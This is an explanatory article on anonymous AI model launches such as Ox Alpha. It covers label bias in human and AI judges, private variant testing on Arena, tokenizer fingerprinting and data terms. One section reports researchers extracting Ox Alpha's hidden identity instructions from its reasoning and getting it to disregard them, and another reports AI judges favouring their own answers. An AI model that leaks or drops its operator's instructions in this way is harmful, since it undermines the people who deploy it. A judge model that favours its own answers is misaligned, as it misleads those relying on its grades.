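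"Improving" a model could mean reviewing its failures or training it on users' conversations, and the two are quite different for those users. The terms vary by model. Ox Alpha's page on OpenRouter ruled out training, so training can't have been the motive there if Z.ai kept its word.

A hidden name could help a company collect text that it wouldn't otherwise get. For example, a programmer who would never send work to a Chinese company might send it to an anonymous one. No company gives this reason in the statements quoted here, and anonymity can also reduce the amount of text a company collects. 极客公园 cites a Reddit user who pointed out that businesses can hardly ever use anonymous models for serious evaluation, because a model may be gone by the time the compliance department approves it. The data therefore probably come mostly from individuals and from teams with looser rules.

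### Publicity

极客公园 concluded about the Chinese launches that "once you pick the right channel, anonymity itself becomes marketing." Z.ai has not put it that way, but it has clearly welcomed the attention. *GLM-5* called Pony Alpha a "sensation" under the heading "Easter Eggs" and published a breakdown of what users had guessed. When Z.ai acknowledged Ox Alpha as its own, it said the model had set records for call volume on both OpenRouter and OpenCode.

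On OpenRouter, Ox Alpha processed about 23.2 trillion tokens in the seven days to 25 August, twice as many as the next model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731. Yicai Global cautioned that this measures only the volume of text, not the number of users, the share of tasks that succeeded, or income. Ox Alpha was also free. Still, a company that wanted only feedback would have little reason to announce a record.

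The guessing brought Ox Alpha attention that a small, cheap model rarely gets. NDTV Profit reported that the mystery had become a talking point in AI circles. Patrick Collison, chief executive of the payments company Stripe, publicly praised the model before anyone had confirmed who made it.

A company that wants publicity has to reveal itself while people are still curious. Z.ai, Xiaomi and Alibaba fit this pattern, since each claimed its models within about a week. Meituan doesn't fit, since it took two months to claim Owl Alpha, and whoever made Cypher Alpha and the Horizon models has apparently never tried to take credit for them.

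OpenAI's trial in April 2025 also looks more like a test than a campaign. On the day GPT-4.1 launched, OpenRouter shut down the free versions and let further requests fail, as it explained in *Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha Reveal* (2025). It didn't want to surprise people with a bill by redirecting their requests to the new model, which cost $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. That was considerate to users, but it gave up a ready-made group of customers.

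### Secrecy towards rivals

The companies barely mention rivals in their own statements, so this motive is mostly guesswork by outsiders, and the evidence for it is weak. Anyone could use Ox Alpha, including engineers at competing companies, and they could easily narrow down who had made it. Xi began by comparing only its context window and maximum answer length with those of the 422 models in OpenRouter's catalogue, which left six candidates.

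A company that worries mainly about competitors would do better to show the model to a few chosen customers and tell nobody else, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos. It also wouldn't drop hints the way Sam Altman and Google's employees did about their models on Arena.

A codename can hide the launch date, price and final product name from rivals for a week or two. That could help companies that time their releases against each other, but it seems a small advantage compared with the others.

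### Hidden names inside products

A company can sell a product under its own brand without revealing which AI model runs it. But a program's request to an AI model usually has to include a label for that model, so an internal name can end up in software that customers run on their own computers.

People discovered what Cursor's Composer 2 was made from in March 2026, when a developer known on X as Fynn intercepted the editor's traffic and found the label "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". The first part refers to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and "rl" almost certainly stands for reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. "At least rename the model ID," Fynn wrote, in a post that got 2.6 million views. Fynn also noticed that Cursor's previous model, Composer 1.5, had blocked this kind of interception, and thought the gap in Composer 2 was probably an oversight. Cursor quickly closed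 it, VentureBeat reported.

Most reasons other companies give for hiding a model's name don't apply here, because Composer 2 was a finished product under Cursor's own brand. VentureBeat inferred two motives for leaving Kimi out. Investors valued Cursor at nearly $30 billion on the premise that it was an AI research company, a claim that sounds less impressive if the research starts from someone else's model. Kimi is also Chinese, and business and government customers increasingly care about that.

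Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the same month, names Kimi K2.5 and explains why Cursor chose it. Cursor's researchers compared possible base models on their knowledge of coding, how well they predicted Cursor's own code and how well they kept track of a program's state. They also considered how efficiently each would run. Cursor could have published these ordinary engineering reasons on launch day, which makes VentureBeat's commercial explanation more plausible, though it remains an inference.

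Moonshot said it was proud that Kimi had provided the foundation for Cursor's model, and that Cursor had access through an authorised partnership with the hosting company Fireworks AI. However, Kimi's licence requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the Kimi K2.5 name prominently. VentureBeat thought Cursor might not have met this requirement at first.

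Z.ai and Cursor both left a Chinese company's name off a model. Z.ai did so to win over users and later claimed credit for the model. In Cursor's case, it took an outsider to reveal the name.

### Free labour and manufactured mystery

Critics object that companies get free testing. 极客公园 wrote that programmers in the Ox Alpha episode acted as trial users, journalists, analysts and test engineers. They also had to work out who ran the model, whether it was any good and what would happen to their data, while the company and the platform knew all of this from the start. OpenRouter's page said the provider would keep users' text, but OpenCode's description of the same model stressed that it would not.

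LMArena answered, "Both model providers and the community benefit from getting this early feedback." Atallah said on Limitless that OpenRouter gives many of its volunteer testers credit to run their benchmarks, so at least some of the labour is partly compensated.

Ordinary users get free computing, which can be worth a lot. At Z.ai's launch prices, the 62 trillion tokens reportedly used during Ox Alpha's week would have cost about $9 million if all of them had been input and $31 million if all had been output. Coding agents read far more than they write, and developers often charge less for repeated input, so the true value was probably close to $9 million or below it. This was a good deal for a hobbyist but a worse one for Batzoglou, who made hundreds of calls and still couldn't tell whose fault the errors were.

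The other objection is that companies create the mystery on purpose. In a post quoted by RTHK, Xiaomi's Luo Fuli described the Hunter Alpha release as "a quiet ambush – not because we planned it", and put it down to how fast the field had moved from chatbots to agents. That may explain why Xiaomi hurried, but it doesn't explain why the model had no name attached. Someone at Xiaomi must have decided to release it anonymously. Xiaomi may well not have expected people to mistake its model for DeepSeek V4, but it let them believe this for a week, when a single post would have corrected them.

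## Does hiding the name make a test fairer?

OpenRouter's founder and Z.ai both defended hidden names as a way to get unbiased judgments. This works only if names affect people's ratings and hiding them removes that bias without adding a new one. Experiments suggest that names do affect ratings, though often only slightly. The second condition is less certain, partly because a codename also lets a developer see its score before deciding whether to publish it.

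### Labels and human raters

Researchers usually look for this kind of bias by showing people the same text under different labels. *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024) asked raters to choose between a human text and an AI version with no labels, correct labels or wrong labels. Without labels, 44% to 52% of raters preferred the human text, depending on the task and the AI model, and raters couldn't reliably tell which text was human. Correct labels raised the human texts' scores by 26% to 35%. Raters also preferred the text labelled "human" when the label was wrong.

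The effect was much smaller in *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions*. Students rated exam questions labelled "ChatGPT-generated" as less relevant and less well worded than questions labelled "human-authored", but every average fell between 5.4 and 6.0 on a seven-point scale. Regardless of the labels, they rated the questions ChatGPT had actually written as slightly more relevant than those written by a medical educator.

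Both experiments compare AI with humans. Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, came closer to the choice between a famous model and a lesser one. They offered 365 British participants two chatbots, one with five stars for performance and the other with three, though both ran on GPT-4o mini. They called both by an invented name, "Gregale", because they expected real brands to skew the results. Of the 173 people who also saw an energy label, 105 picked the five-star chatbot and 68 the greener three-star one. Those who picked the three-star chatbot reported lower satisfaction (a median of 5.33 against 6.00) and rated its quality lower (5.00 against 5.33), although only the labels differed. But participants chose their own chatbot, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much they expected from AI.

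Z.ai was specifically worried about bias against Chinese models. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, had 403 American adults debate a chatbot introduced as either American ("DiscoveryAI") or Chinese ("ZhengheAI"). Both were GPT-4o. Before the debate, people had less human-like trust in the Chinese one, but they trusted its abilities just as much, and it changed their minds just as effectively. This suggests that a Chinese name discourages people from starting a conversation more than it affects their opinion afterwards. If so, hiding the name does more to get people to try a Chinese model than to make their judgment of it fairer. But the experiment measured persuasion, and a programmer judging code may react differently.

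None of these four experiments showed people the same answer under rival AI companies' names and asked them to rate it, which is the comparison most relevant to hidden-name launches.

### Labels and AI judges

Researchers have made that comparison with AI judges, which are models that grade other models' answers. Developers use them because human graders are slow and expensive.

In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write blog posts on ten titles. Each model then judged all 30 posts with no labels, with true labels and with two sets of false labels. Gemini picked its own post as the best 45% of the time without labels but 11% with true labels. Claude never picked Gemini's post when the labels were true. It chose its own posts 60% of the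 time under their true label but 18% when they were labeled as Gemini's. Ratings for separate qualities such as coherence moved much less, by at most 12 percentage points, because picking a winner turns small differences in rating into large differences in votes.

Ten titles is a small sample, and Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found another problem. Because the labels were real model names, the experiment can't separate a judge's preference for itself from the effect of the brand's reputation. This matters for studying what causes the bias, but less for deciding whether to hide a name, since a codename hides both the model's identity and its brand.

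*Question Answering on Patient Medical Records with Private Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) also found that labels affected the results. GPT-4o compared smaller models' answers with its own, and showed little bias when the answers had no names. When it could see which answer was its own, the smaller models' win rate fell by 13 points.

The effects look smaller in newer models. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) changed only the filenames of four of his own unpublished texts, for example from "Document" to "Document_from_Claude". GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each scored every version 152 times, for 10,944 scores in all. On a ten-point scale, an AI company's label lowered the average score by 0.09 points with GPT as the judge and by 0.20 with Gemini, and raised it by 0.12 with Claude.

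Some individual documents showed larger differences than these averages. Claude scored one text 0.75 points higher under its own name than under its rivals' names, and another 0.56 points lower. Popov then ran a second experiment with 90 AI-written texts and 25,920 scores. All three judges marked texts down by 0.11 to 0.13 points when the filename credited an AI model instead of a person. Only Gemini clearly favoured its own name on its own texts, by 0.16 points. Part of the difference from the 2025 results may come from the method, because a filename is a weaker hint than an explicit author label.

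Leaving the name off can also bias a test. Popov found that texts with no informative name often scored lower than texts with either a person's or an AI's name. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash pairs of answers labelled with invented sources. The judges favoured answers attributed to experts, then humans, then AI models, and ranked "unknown" last. If a test shows an AI judge a label such as "Stealth", the label could lower the model's score. A fair blind test has to hide every competitor's name, as Arena does.

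Judges can still prefer a familiar kind of answer when every name is hidden. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then rank all eight answers to each question without seeing the names. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models ranked them, by an average of 1.22 places. When the researchers revealed the names for 200 of the questions, this bias shrank by about 0.09 places, so hiding the names had not reduced it. The likely cause is style, because a model can prefer writing that resembles its own without seeing a label.

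Hiding a model's name removes reputation bias, which varies a lot in size between experiments. Judges' own tastes can still affect the results, including when the judges are human voters.

### Private tests on Arena

Since Arena's voting is blind anyway, a codename's benefit to the developer is a private look at the model's rating and the chance to withdraw it. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper from April 2025, argues that this distorts the ranking. Several of its researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the site, and they disclosed this. Arena also has an interest, since it sells evaluations to AI developers, according to its FAQ.

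The researchers sampled Arena's battles (match-ups between two models) from January to March 2025. They added a question asking each unnamed model who had trained it, and counted a model as a company's if it kept giving that company's name. They traced 27 private variants, with codenames such as "kronus" and "polus", to Meta, which was preparing to release Llama 4. They traced ten to Google and one to the start-up Reka. Another 16 Meta variants on Arena's separate ranking for image tasks brought Meta's total to 43.

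The count is approximate because models often get their own origins wrong. Some test entries that Arena had built answered that they were ChatGPT, and the researchers had to reassign them. The sample also covers the weeks when Meta was preparing a big launch, so it probably makes Meta look more unusual than it was.

The researchers found no private variants from university laboratories and concluded that Arena had told only certain companies about private testing. LMArena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. But in the same reply, LMArena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that everyone could test several variants. A small laboratory reading the old rules could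 easily have missed that option.

The other complaint was that developers had unequal access to battles. Developers learn from each battle what people ask and how they vote, so they get more information from a model that appears more often. A single Google or OpenAI model appeared in as many as 34% of a day's battles, while no Reka model appeared in more than 3.3%. Over the whole period, OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. Developers also get more data by entering more variants. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

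LMArena said that it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that the biggest companies often had several of them. It also disputed the paper's figure of 8.8% for open models and said the true share was 40.9%. This disagreement was mostly about definitions. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models, and the paper counts models with downloadable weights separately, at 29.7%. Together they make up about 39%, close to LMArena's number.

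To measure how much the data helped, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model, with Arena conversations making up none, 30% or 70% of the training text. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users, with GPT-4o as the judge. The win rate against a small Llama model was 23.5% with no Arena data, 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the copies with Arena data did slightly worse than the one without. LMArena answered that a fixed set of prompts with an AI judge isn't the same as its live site with human voters. That is a fair objection to the size of the gain. However, GPT-4o judged all three copies, so its biases can't easily explain why the win rate rose with the amount of Arena data, unless the data taught the model a style that GPT-4o liked.

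### How much the best of 20 gains

Suppose a developer tests several variants and publishes only the highest score. The published score will tend to be above the average of the group, even if the developer does nothing else. If the measured scores follow a bell curve, the expected highest score is

average + multiplier × standard deviation

The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical score falls from the average, and the multiplier depends only on the number of variants. The third column of this table assumes a standard deviation of 25 points. The last column assumes a standard deviation of 11 points and that all the variants are equally good, so their scores differ only by luck.

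| Variants tested | Multiplier | Expected gain, scores varying by 25 points | Expected gain from luck alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 29 | 13 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 47 | 21 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 50 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 56 | 25 |

On Arena's scale, a 47-point lead means voters should prefer the higher-rated model about 57% of the time. That is a modest difference in quality, but it makes a large difference to a model's rank when the top models are close together.

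Testing five variants gives more than half the gain of testing 50. *The Leaderboard Illusion* suggested limiting each developer to about three variants at a time, but the best of three would still gain 21 points on these assumptions. A limit therefore helps less than requiring developers to publish every score, which was the paper's first recommendation.

The researchers got a similar result from a simulation. They gave a family of variants an average score of 1200, simulated battles, and found that testing 20 variants raised the expected best score by about 50 points, which fits a standard deviation of about 27. A summary box in the same paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, which would require a standard deviation of about 65. LMArena disputed the higher figure, saying the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. It was right that the gain depends almost entirely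 on the spread, and the real spread among a company's variants is not public because Arena doesn't publish the scores of withdrawn models.

With Arena's minimum of 1,000 votes, luck alone typically moves a model's rating by about 11 points. This rough estimate assumes equally good opponents and ignores ties. The model's share of wins will typically be about 1.6 percentage points off its true value, and near 50%, each percentage point is worth about seven rating points. With 3,000 votes, the effect of luck falls to about six rating points.

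LMArena estimated that private testing adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The rough method used here gives a similar 14 points for luck alone. LMArena's estimate therefore seems to measure only the gain from luck, while the 50 points in the paper's simulation also include real differences between the variants, so the two sides were partly arguing about different quantities.

If a developer's scores vary by 25 points and luck accounts for 11 of those, real differences account for about 22, because the two parts add up as squares. About four-fifths of the expected gain from testing 20 variants is then real. The winner would be about 38 points better than the average variant, and the other nine points of its measured lead would disappear if Arena tested it again from scratch.

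If the developer releases the winning variant, the real part of the gain benefits users, because they get a model that Arena's voters like more. It can still be unfair to a competitor that entered only one model and had no chance to choose. The part from luck doesn't help users, and it makes the developer's model look better than it is. If the developer releases a different variant, the whole gain is misleading, including the part that was real in the test.

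In March 2025, Cohere's researchers entered two identical copies of an image-reading model, Aya Vision 8B, on Arena's live site without telling Arena that they were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

LMArena replied that the gap was ordinary noise because the identical copies' margins of error overlapped. It was right, since with the published margins, two identical models would end up at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time. But this doesn't really answer the complaint, because a developer that can choose the better of the two results gains four places from noise. The 38-point gap between the larger versions would occur by chance only about once in 35 tries, so some of it is probably real.

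Small tests off Arena have the same weakness, as with Ox Alpha's early score, which fell on a larger set of tasks.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. One of them, Maverick, beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on Arena, according to *Arena (AI platform)*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. The version on Arena, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was not the version people could download.

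In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog on 8 April, Arena said the experimental model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. It also said that Meta's reading of Arena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". Arena released more than 2,000 of the model's battles for the public to check, added the downloadable version to the site, and said it would update its rules.

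Maverick's entry on Arena had Meta's name on it instead of a codename, and the word "Experimental" hinted that it was unusual. Still, most readers of the ranking couldn't tell that the score belonged to a model they couldn't get. The experimental version may well have been one of the 27 private variants that the researchers counted, but its problem wasn't a lucky score. Voters preferred it and would probably have preferred it again in a second round. Collecting more votes corrects for luck, but the score would still have belonged to the wrong model.

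The episode also weakens an argument LMArena made in reply to the paper, that any sizeable boost in a score has to come from a better model. Maverick's boost came partly from tuning the model to please voters, and Meta's downloadable version didn't include that tuning. Blind voting didn't prevent this, because the voters were reacting to the answers, not to Meta's name.

### Arena's rules in late 2026

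LMSYS's original policy was short. LMSYS listed a public model once its rating settled, and a developer could get a day's notice on request. By late October 2026, the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* were longer.

Developers can still test unreleased models under codenames. The policy now explicitly allows them to test multiple variants, "subject to our system's constraints", but does not specify how many.

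If the developer later releases the model, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in. This policy is broader than the plan LMArena announced in 2025, which would have applied only when a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. However, the current policy doesn't specify how many new votes are enough, while the 2025 plan required 2,000.

It also doesn't specify whether the votes from the private test stay in the score. If they do, new votes shrink the lucky gain but don't remove it. For example, if a model had 1,000 votes from its private test and then collected 2,000 new ones, about a third of the gain would remain, or three of the nine points in the earlier example. That is small enough to support LMArena's view that this part of the problem fades quickly.

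Arena has stricter rules to prevent a repeat of the Maverick case. A developer who wants a public score before the general release must publicly promise that the model will be available within two weeks and confirm in writing that the released version will be identical to the tested one. It must also keep the model available to Arena for at least 30 days. If the released version differs, Arena removes the model from its ranking until it can retest it. For a model that launches after an ordinary codenamed test, the main safeguard is instead the new votes people cast on the version Arena runs after the launch.

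Arena made a smaller change between April and October. The April version let the developer of a public model choose its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. These instructions can change a model's tone and the length of its answers, so a developer could have tuned its Arena entry without changing the model. The October version no longer mentions this option.

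Under the October policy, public models usually have an equal chance of appearing in battles, with some adjustments. The policy no longer includes the April version's example of showing new and leading models more often. At least one model in every battle must be public, and at least 20% of battles must involve only public models, so unreleased models can supply up to 40% of the answers voters see. Arena also keeps a public list of the models it has retired from battles. The researchers had asked for this after finding that 205 models had quietly stopped appearing, when only 47 were officially listed as retired.

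Arena did not adopt the paper's main proposals. Developers can still withdraw a codenamed model, and Arena doesn't publish the scores of variants that developers never release. Its policy doesn't require developers to disclose how many variants they tried, so readers of the ranking can't tell whether a score came from a company's only attempt or the best of 27.

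## Can users find out who runs an unnamed model, and what do they risk if they cannot?

Users can often work out which company made an unnamed model, but they can't be sure until the company confirms it. A likely answer is enough for a programmer choosing a free tool, but probably not for a business about to send its source code to an unidentified company's servers. Ox Alpha is the best case for studying both situations, because outsiders examined it closely, a great many people sent it real work, and Z.ai confirmed within a week that it had made the model.

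### Ox Alpha's six days

OpenRouter listed Ox Alpha free of charge on Thursday 20 August 2026. The model had a million-token context window, accepted text, images and video, and could write up to 131,072 tokens in reply. OpenCode began offering it the same day. OpenRouter told users by email that free access would run until Monday 24 August, while OpenCode promised a full week, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha* (2026).

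People quickly gave the model long jobs and a lot of freedom. One developer had it build a product from scratch in four and a half hours, during which it bought a domain and set up the product's cloud services. Another left it working on an animated ocean for almost 11 hours. The Ukrainian news site 24 Канал reported both cases in *Тепер ми знаємо, хто стояв за вірусною ШІ-моделлю Ox Alpha* (2026).

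On Wednesday 26 August, Z.ai announced that Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash, and the free version on OpenRouter stopped working the same day. The model has 320 billion parameters but uses only 18 billion at a time, which makes it cheap to run, according to TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026).

News reports give two figures for how much text the model handled on OpenRouter, and both are probably right. Yicai Global reported 23.2 trillion tokens up to 25 August, the day before the reveal. 24 Канал reported 27.2 trillion tokens and more than 343 million requests for "one week", without dates. The gap of four trillion is about what one more day would add, since the daily peak was above five trillion, according to Netcraft's *Nobody Claimed Ox Alpha, So Its Impersonators Went Unchallenged* (2026). The better figure for the whole trial on OpenRouter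 is therefore 27 trillion.

Neither figure includes OpenCode. Exame's *O misterioso modelo de IA da China que roda em chips chineses* (2026) put the combined total for the two services at 62 trillion tokens, so roughly 35 trillion must have gone through OpenCode. The average request on OpenRouter was about 79,000 tokens, the length of a short novel. Requests of this size are normal for coding agents, which resend large parts of a project at every step, and they give an idea of how much user code reached the unnamed provider.

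### What a model's traces give away

Fingerprinting means inferring who made or runs a model from technical traces in its replies. The most useful trace is the number of tokens each request used, which most services report because they charge by the token. Different companies' tokenizers split the same text differently, so their counts can differ.

The blogger davedean (2026) explained the method in *Identifying Pony Alpha* with an invented example. Suppose one tokenizer treats "elephant" as a single token and another splits it into four. A tester sends "Hello" and the service reports 2,014 tokens, nearly all of them from hidden instructions that the service adds to every request. The tester then sends "Hello elephant" and the count rises to 2,018. The word added four tokens, so the model uses the second tokenizer. Subtracting the first count from the second cancels out the tokens from the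 hidden instructions, however many there are.

Two days after Pony Alpha appeared, davedean ran 17 short texts through it, including Russian, Chinese, computer code, a long number and a row of emoji, and compared the token counts with those of four published tokenizers. GLM-4's tokenizer matched on 16 of the 17. Qwen's matched on 11, and DeepSeek's and Llama's on 10 each.

These scores make the test look more decisive than it was. Six of the texts gave the same count with all four tokenizers, so they couldn't be used to tell the tokenizers apart. Only two matched GLM-4 alone. One was a 15-digit number, and the other was a pair of special markers that GLM models use to open a text. A GLM tokenizer counts the markers as two tokens, while the others cut them into six or eight pieces. The row of emoji was the only text that didn't match GLM-4, and davedean took this as a sign that Pony Alpha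 had an updated tokenizer and was therefore a new model.

Z.ai confirmed the conclusion three days later. But the method identifies a family of models, not a particular one, as davedean pointed out. The guess that Pony Alpha was GLM-5 was based on Z.ai's statement that GLM-5 would come out that month. Some people also found a clue in the name, since 2026 is the Year of the Horse, according to the Hugging Face commentary on *GLM-5*.

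Three other traces come from the software around the model. Companies word and structure their error messages differently, so a "too many requests" error from OpenAI has different fields from one from Anthropic. Each company also has its own format for the identifiers it attaches to replies. The layout of tool calls, the structured requests a model sends to have a program do something such as open a file, varies between companies too.

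OpenRouter had about 24 hours to try to hide these traces before OpenAI's 2025 trial went live. The team rewrote the error messages and changed the identifiers on the replies, which team member Tovan told Roo Code took "a lot of double and triple checking". The disguise was good enough for casual users, but what Tovan called "the nerdier people in the AI scene" noticed the tokenization and the tool calls and were soon posting about them on Twitter.

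The team had expected this. A router can easily rewrite an error message, but the developer trained the model with its tokenizer, which can't be replaced for a week-long trial. OpenRouter could have reported false token counts, but coding tools use those counts to work out how much room is left in the context window, so false ones would probably have caused problems for testers. Roo Code advises other companies to plan for discovery and try only to control when the announcement happens.

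### Asking the model

The simplest test is to ask the model who made it, but the answer is weak evidence. A developer can train a model to give a particular answer, and whoever runs it can add standing instructions about what to call itself. Otherwise, the model gives the answer its training text makes most likely, and that text often mentions a few famous chatbots.

*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) describes models that named the wrong model or creator when asked directly, and others that referred users to a different company's documentation. In *STEMMA* (2026), researchers pressed a range of models about their identity. Most of those that claimed another company as their maker named companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A user therefore learns very little when an unnamed model calls itself ChatGPT.

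Ox Alpha had instructions to identify itself only as "ox-alpha", from an undisclosed organization. In Dejan's *Ox Alpha is GLM*, Dan Petrovic describes getting the model to repeat these instructions in its written reasoning. When he then sent it the same instructions as an ordinary message, it declined to follow them and replied that it was GLM, made by Z.ai.

That answer was right. But a month later, when a user got past Union Alpha's instructions in much the same way, the answer was OpenAI, which was wrong. Before the reveal, nobody could have told from the answers alone which one was right.

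A model's true answer can also mislead users. StratNews Global's *Is This Mystery AI DeepSeek's Next Move?* pointed out that the knowledge cut-off Hunter Alpha gave matched DeepSeek's. The match encouraged the wrong guess that DeepSeek had made the model, which was Xiaomi's. Companies that train models at around the same time can easily end up with the same cut-off.

Petrovic also tested Ox Alpha's writing style, using an ordinary file-compression program. Such programs save space by finding repeated patterns, so two texts with similar habits compress better together than apart. If C is the compressed length of a text, and xy is text x followed by text y, the distance between them is

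(C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) ÷ the larger of C(x) and C(y)

A smaller distance means the texts are more alike. Petrovic compared 14 texts by Ox Alpha with 293 texts by five known models, and assigned each Ox Alpha text to the model that had written most of the five texts nearest to it. Seven went to GLM-5.3, three to Claude Opus 5, and the other four to two Gemini models and GPT-5.5.

Random guessing would have matched about three of the 14 texts to GLM-5.3, so the style did point towards Z.ai. However, the test matched half of the texts to other models. It could also choose only among the five models Petrovic included, so it would have picked one of them even if Microsoft or Xiaomi had made Ox Alpha.

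### A good match and some bad guesses

A developer known as unclecode, who wrote a popular web-crawling program, made the most careful attempt to identify Ox Alpha during the trial. His tool, modelprint, sends nine probes to an anonymous model and compares the responses with those of known models. Ox Alpha matched GLM-5.3 on six of the nine, including all four that measure token counts. No other company's closest model matched more than two of those four, SiliconANGLE reported.

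He warned in the tool's documentation that "matching fingerprints prove shared infrastructure, not identity," because a company can run two different models on the same system. Ox Alpha turned out to be GLM-5.3-Flash, which has less than half as many parameters as GLM-5.3. Anyone who concluded from the six matches that they were using GLM-5.3 had identified the company correctly but not the model.

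Other evidence also pointed to Z.ai. According to 24 Канал, testers found that the model's token counts matched those of the GLM-5 family on all 95 texts they tried. Malformed requests produced the same error codes, and the model processed video the same way as Z.ai's GLM-5V-Turbo.

Even so, opinion moved away from the right answer for a while. Some testers thought the token counts fitted OpenAI's cl100k_base tokenizer, which seemed odd for a Chinese model, and suspicion shifted to Microsoft and its MAI models. By the weekend, people had little confidence in any theory. The Next Web's *A free AI model is winning over developers* reported AI analyst Andrew Curran's remark that certainty had fallen overnight. Other people guessed Xiaomi, and some took vague posts by Google employees as a hint that the model was a new Gemini.

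The argument for Microsoft was weaker than it sounded because OpenAI has published cl100k_base, so any developer can build on it. GLM's tokenizer may well share much of cl100k_base's vocabulary, which would explain why the same token counts could point to either Z.ai or Microsoft.

People can also keep repeating wrong guesses long after a model's maker is revealed. In late August the online education company DeepLearning.AI published a newsletter, *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha*, that summarized the theories about the model's origin. It listed DeepSeek as a candidate partly because of "V4's similar 'Hunter Alpha' debut", although Xiaomi had claimed Hunter Alpha five months earlier. The newsletter treated DeepSeek as unlikely, for sound reasons such as mismatched token counts. But its readers would have come away thinking that DeepSeek had a history of anonymous launches, when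 the only evidence for this was a rumour that had already proved false.

### How often fingerprinting fails

Ox Alpha makes token counting look more reliable than it is. Chen (2026), in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, tested how well it can tell whether two models belong to the same family. For each of 30 texts, he subtracted one model's token count from the other's. If the models share a tokenizer, the difference should be the same every time, because only the hidden instructions differ. The score is

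texts with the most common difference ÷ texts with usable counts

Chen set a threshold of 0.725 using 12 pairs of models whose families he knew, and at that threshold the method sorted all 12 correctly. He then tested the method, unchanged, on 12 new pairs. Six gave no usable result because a service limited the number of requests, refused them under its data policy or left out the token counts. Among the other six, the method got both unrelated pairs right but missed two of the four related pairs.

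One pair the method missed was two versions of DeepSeek V4, which scored only 0.43, while some unrelated pairs in the first set scored as high as 0.53. With so few pairs, the real detection rate could be anywhere between 15% and 85%, so the study shows that the method can fail but gives little indication of how often.

Z.ai's models were among the easy ones to identify. GLM-5.3-Flash and the older GLM-5.2 scored a perfect 1.0 in all three runs. This helps explain why people could recognize Pony Alpha and Ox Alpha so quickly, and suggests that a company that changes its tokenizer between models would be much harder to identify. Chen also notes that a dishonest service could rewrite the counts it reports.

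Methods that study the model's answers do better, at least in the laboratory. In *AdaptPrint*, Li, Zhang and Meng (2026) first ask the unknown model a question suited to the service it powers, such as a medical question for a medical assistant. They then use the reply to test known models, checking how similarly each one answers the question, continues the reply and handles a follow-up. With 27 candidates and 18 sets of hidden instructions, the method's first choice was right 80.6% of the time, and the right model was among its first five choices 92.1% of the time.

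That is a large improvement on the best earlier method, which was right about 48% of the time, but about one in five first guesses was still wrong. The method can also identify a model only if that model is on its list, and models launched under hidden names are usually ones that nobody outside the company has seen. Li and colleagues found that their method was good at recognizing when none of the candidates fitted, but users would only have learned from this that the model was new. Comparing Union Alpha with models from better-known companies could not have identified Unbiased as its maker.

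*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) explains that testers get much more reliable results when they can examine a model's weights than when they can only send it questions. Outsiders could examine Ox Alpha's weights from 26 August, when Z.ai published them. By then, users of the free version had already sent their text.

### Three statements about the same data

Users can know who probably made a model and still not know what will happen to their text. The services that offered Ox Alpha gave three different accounts of this.

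| Statement | Does the provider keep users' text? | May it train on the text? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenRouter's listing for Ox Alpha | Yes | No |
| OpenRouter's general terms for anonymous previews | Yes | Yes, and also use it for evaluation and improvement |
| OpenCode's description of Ox Alpha | No | Not if it keeps nothing |

The two OpenRouter statements can both hold, because the general terms set the limit on what a provider may do and the listing narrowed it for one model. OpenRouter wrote on the listing that the general terms covered "all other use", which suggests that the promise not to train took priority. A user who read only the general terms would have thought that training was allowed.

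The difference between OpenRouter's and OpenCode's statements is harder to explain. The provider may have agreed to different rules with each service, keeping text sent through one and deleting text sent through the other. Otherwise, one of the statements was wrong. Users couldn't ask the provider which explanation was correct because they didn't know who the provider was.

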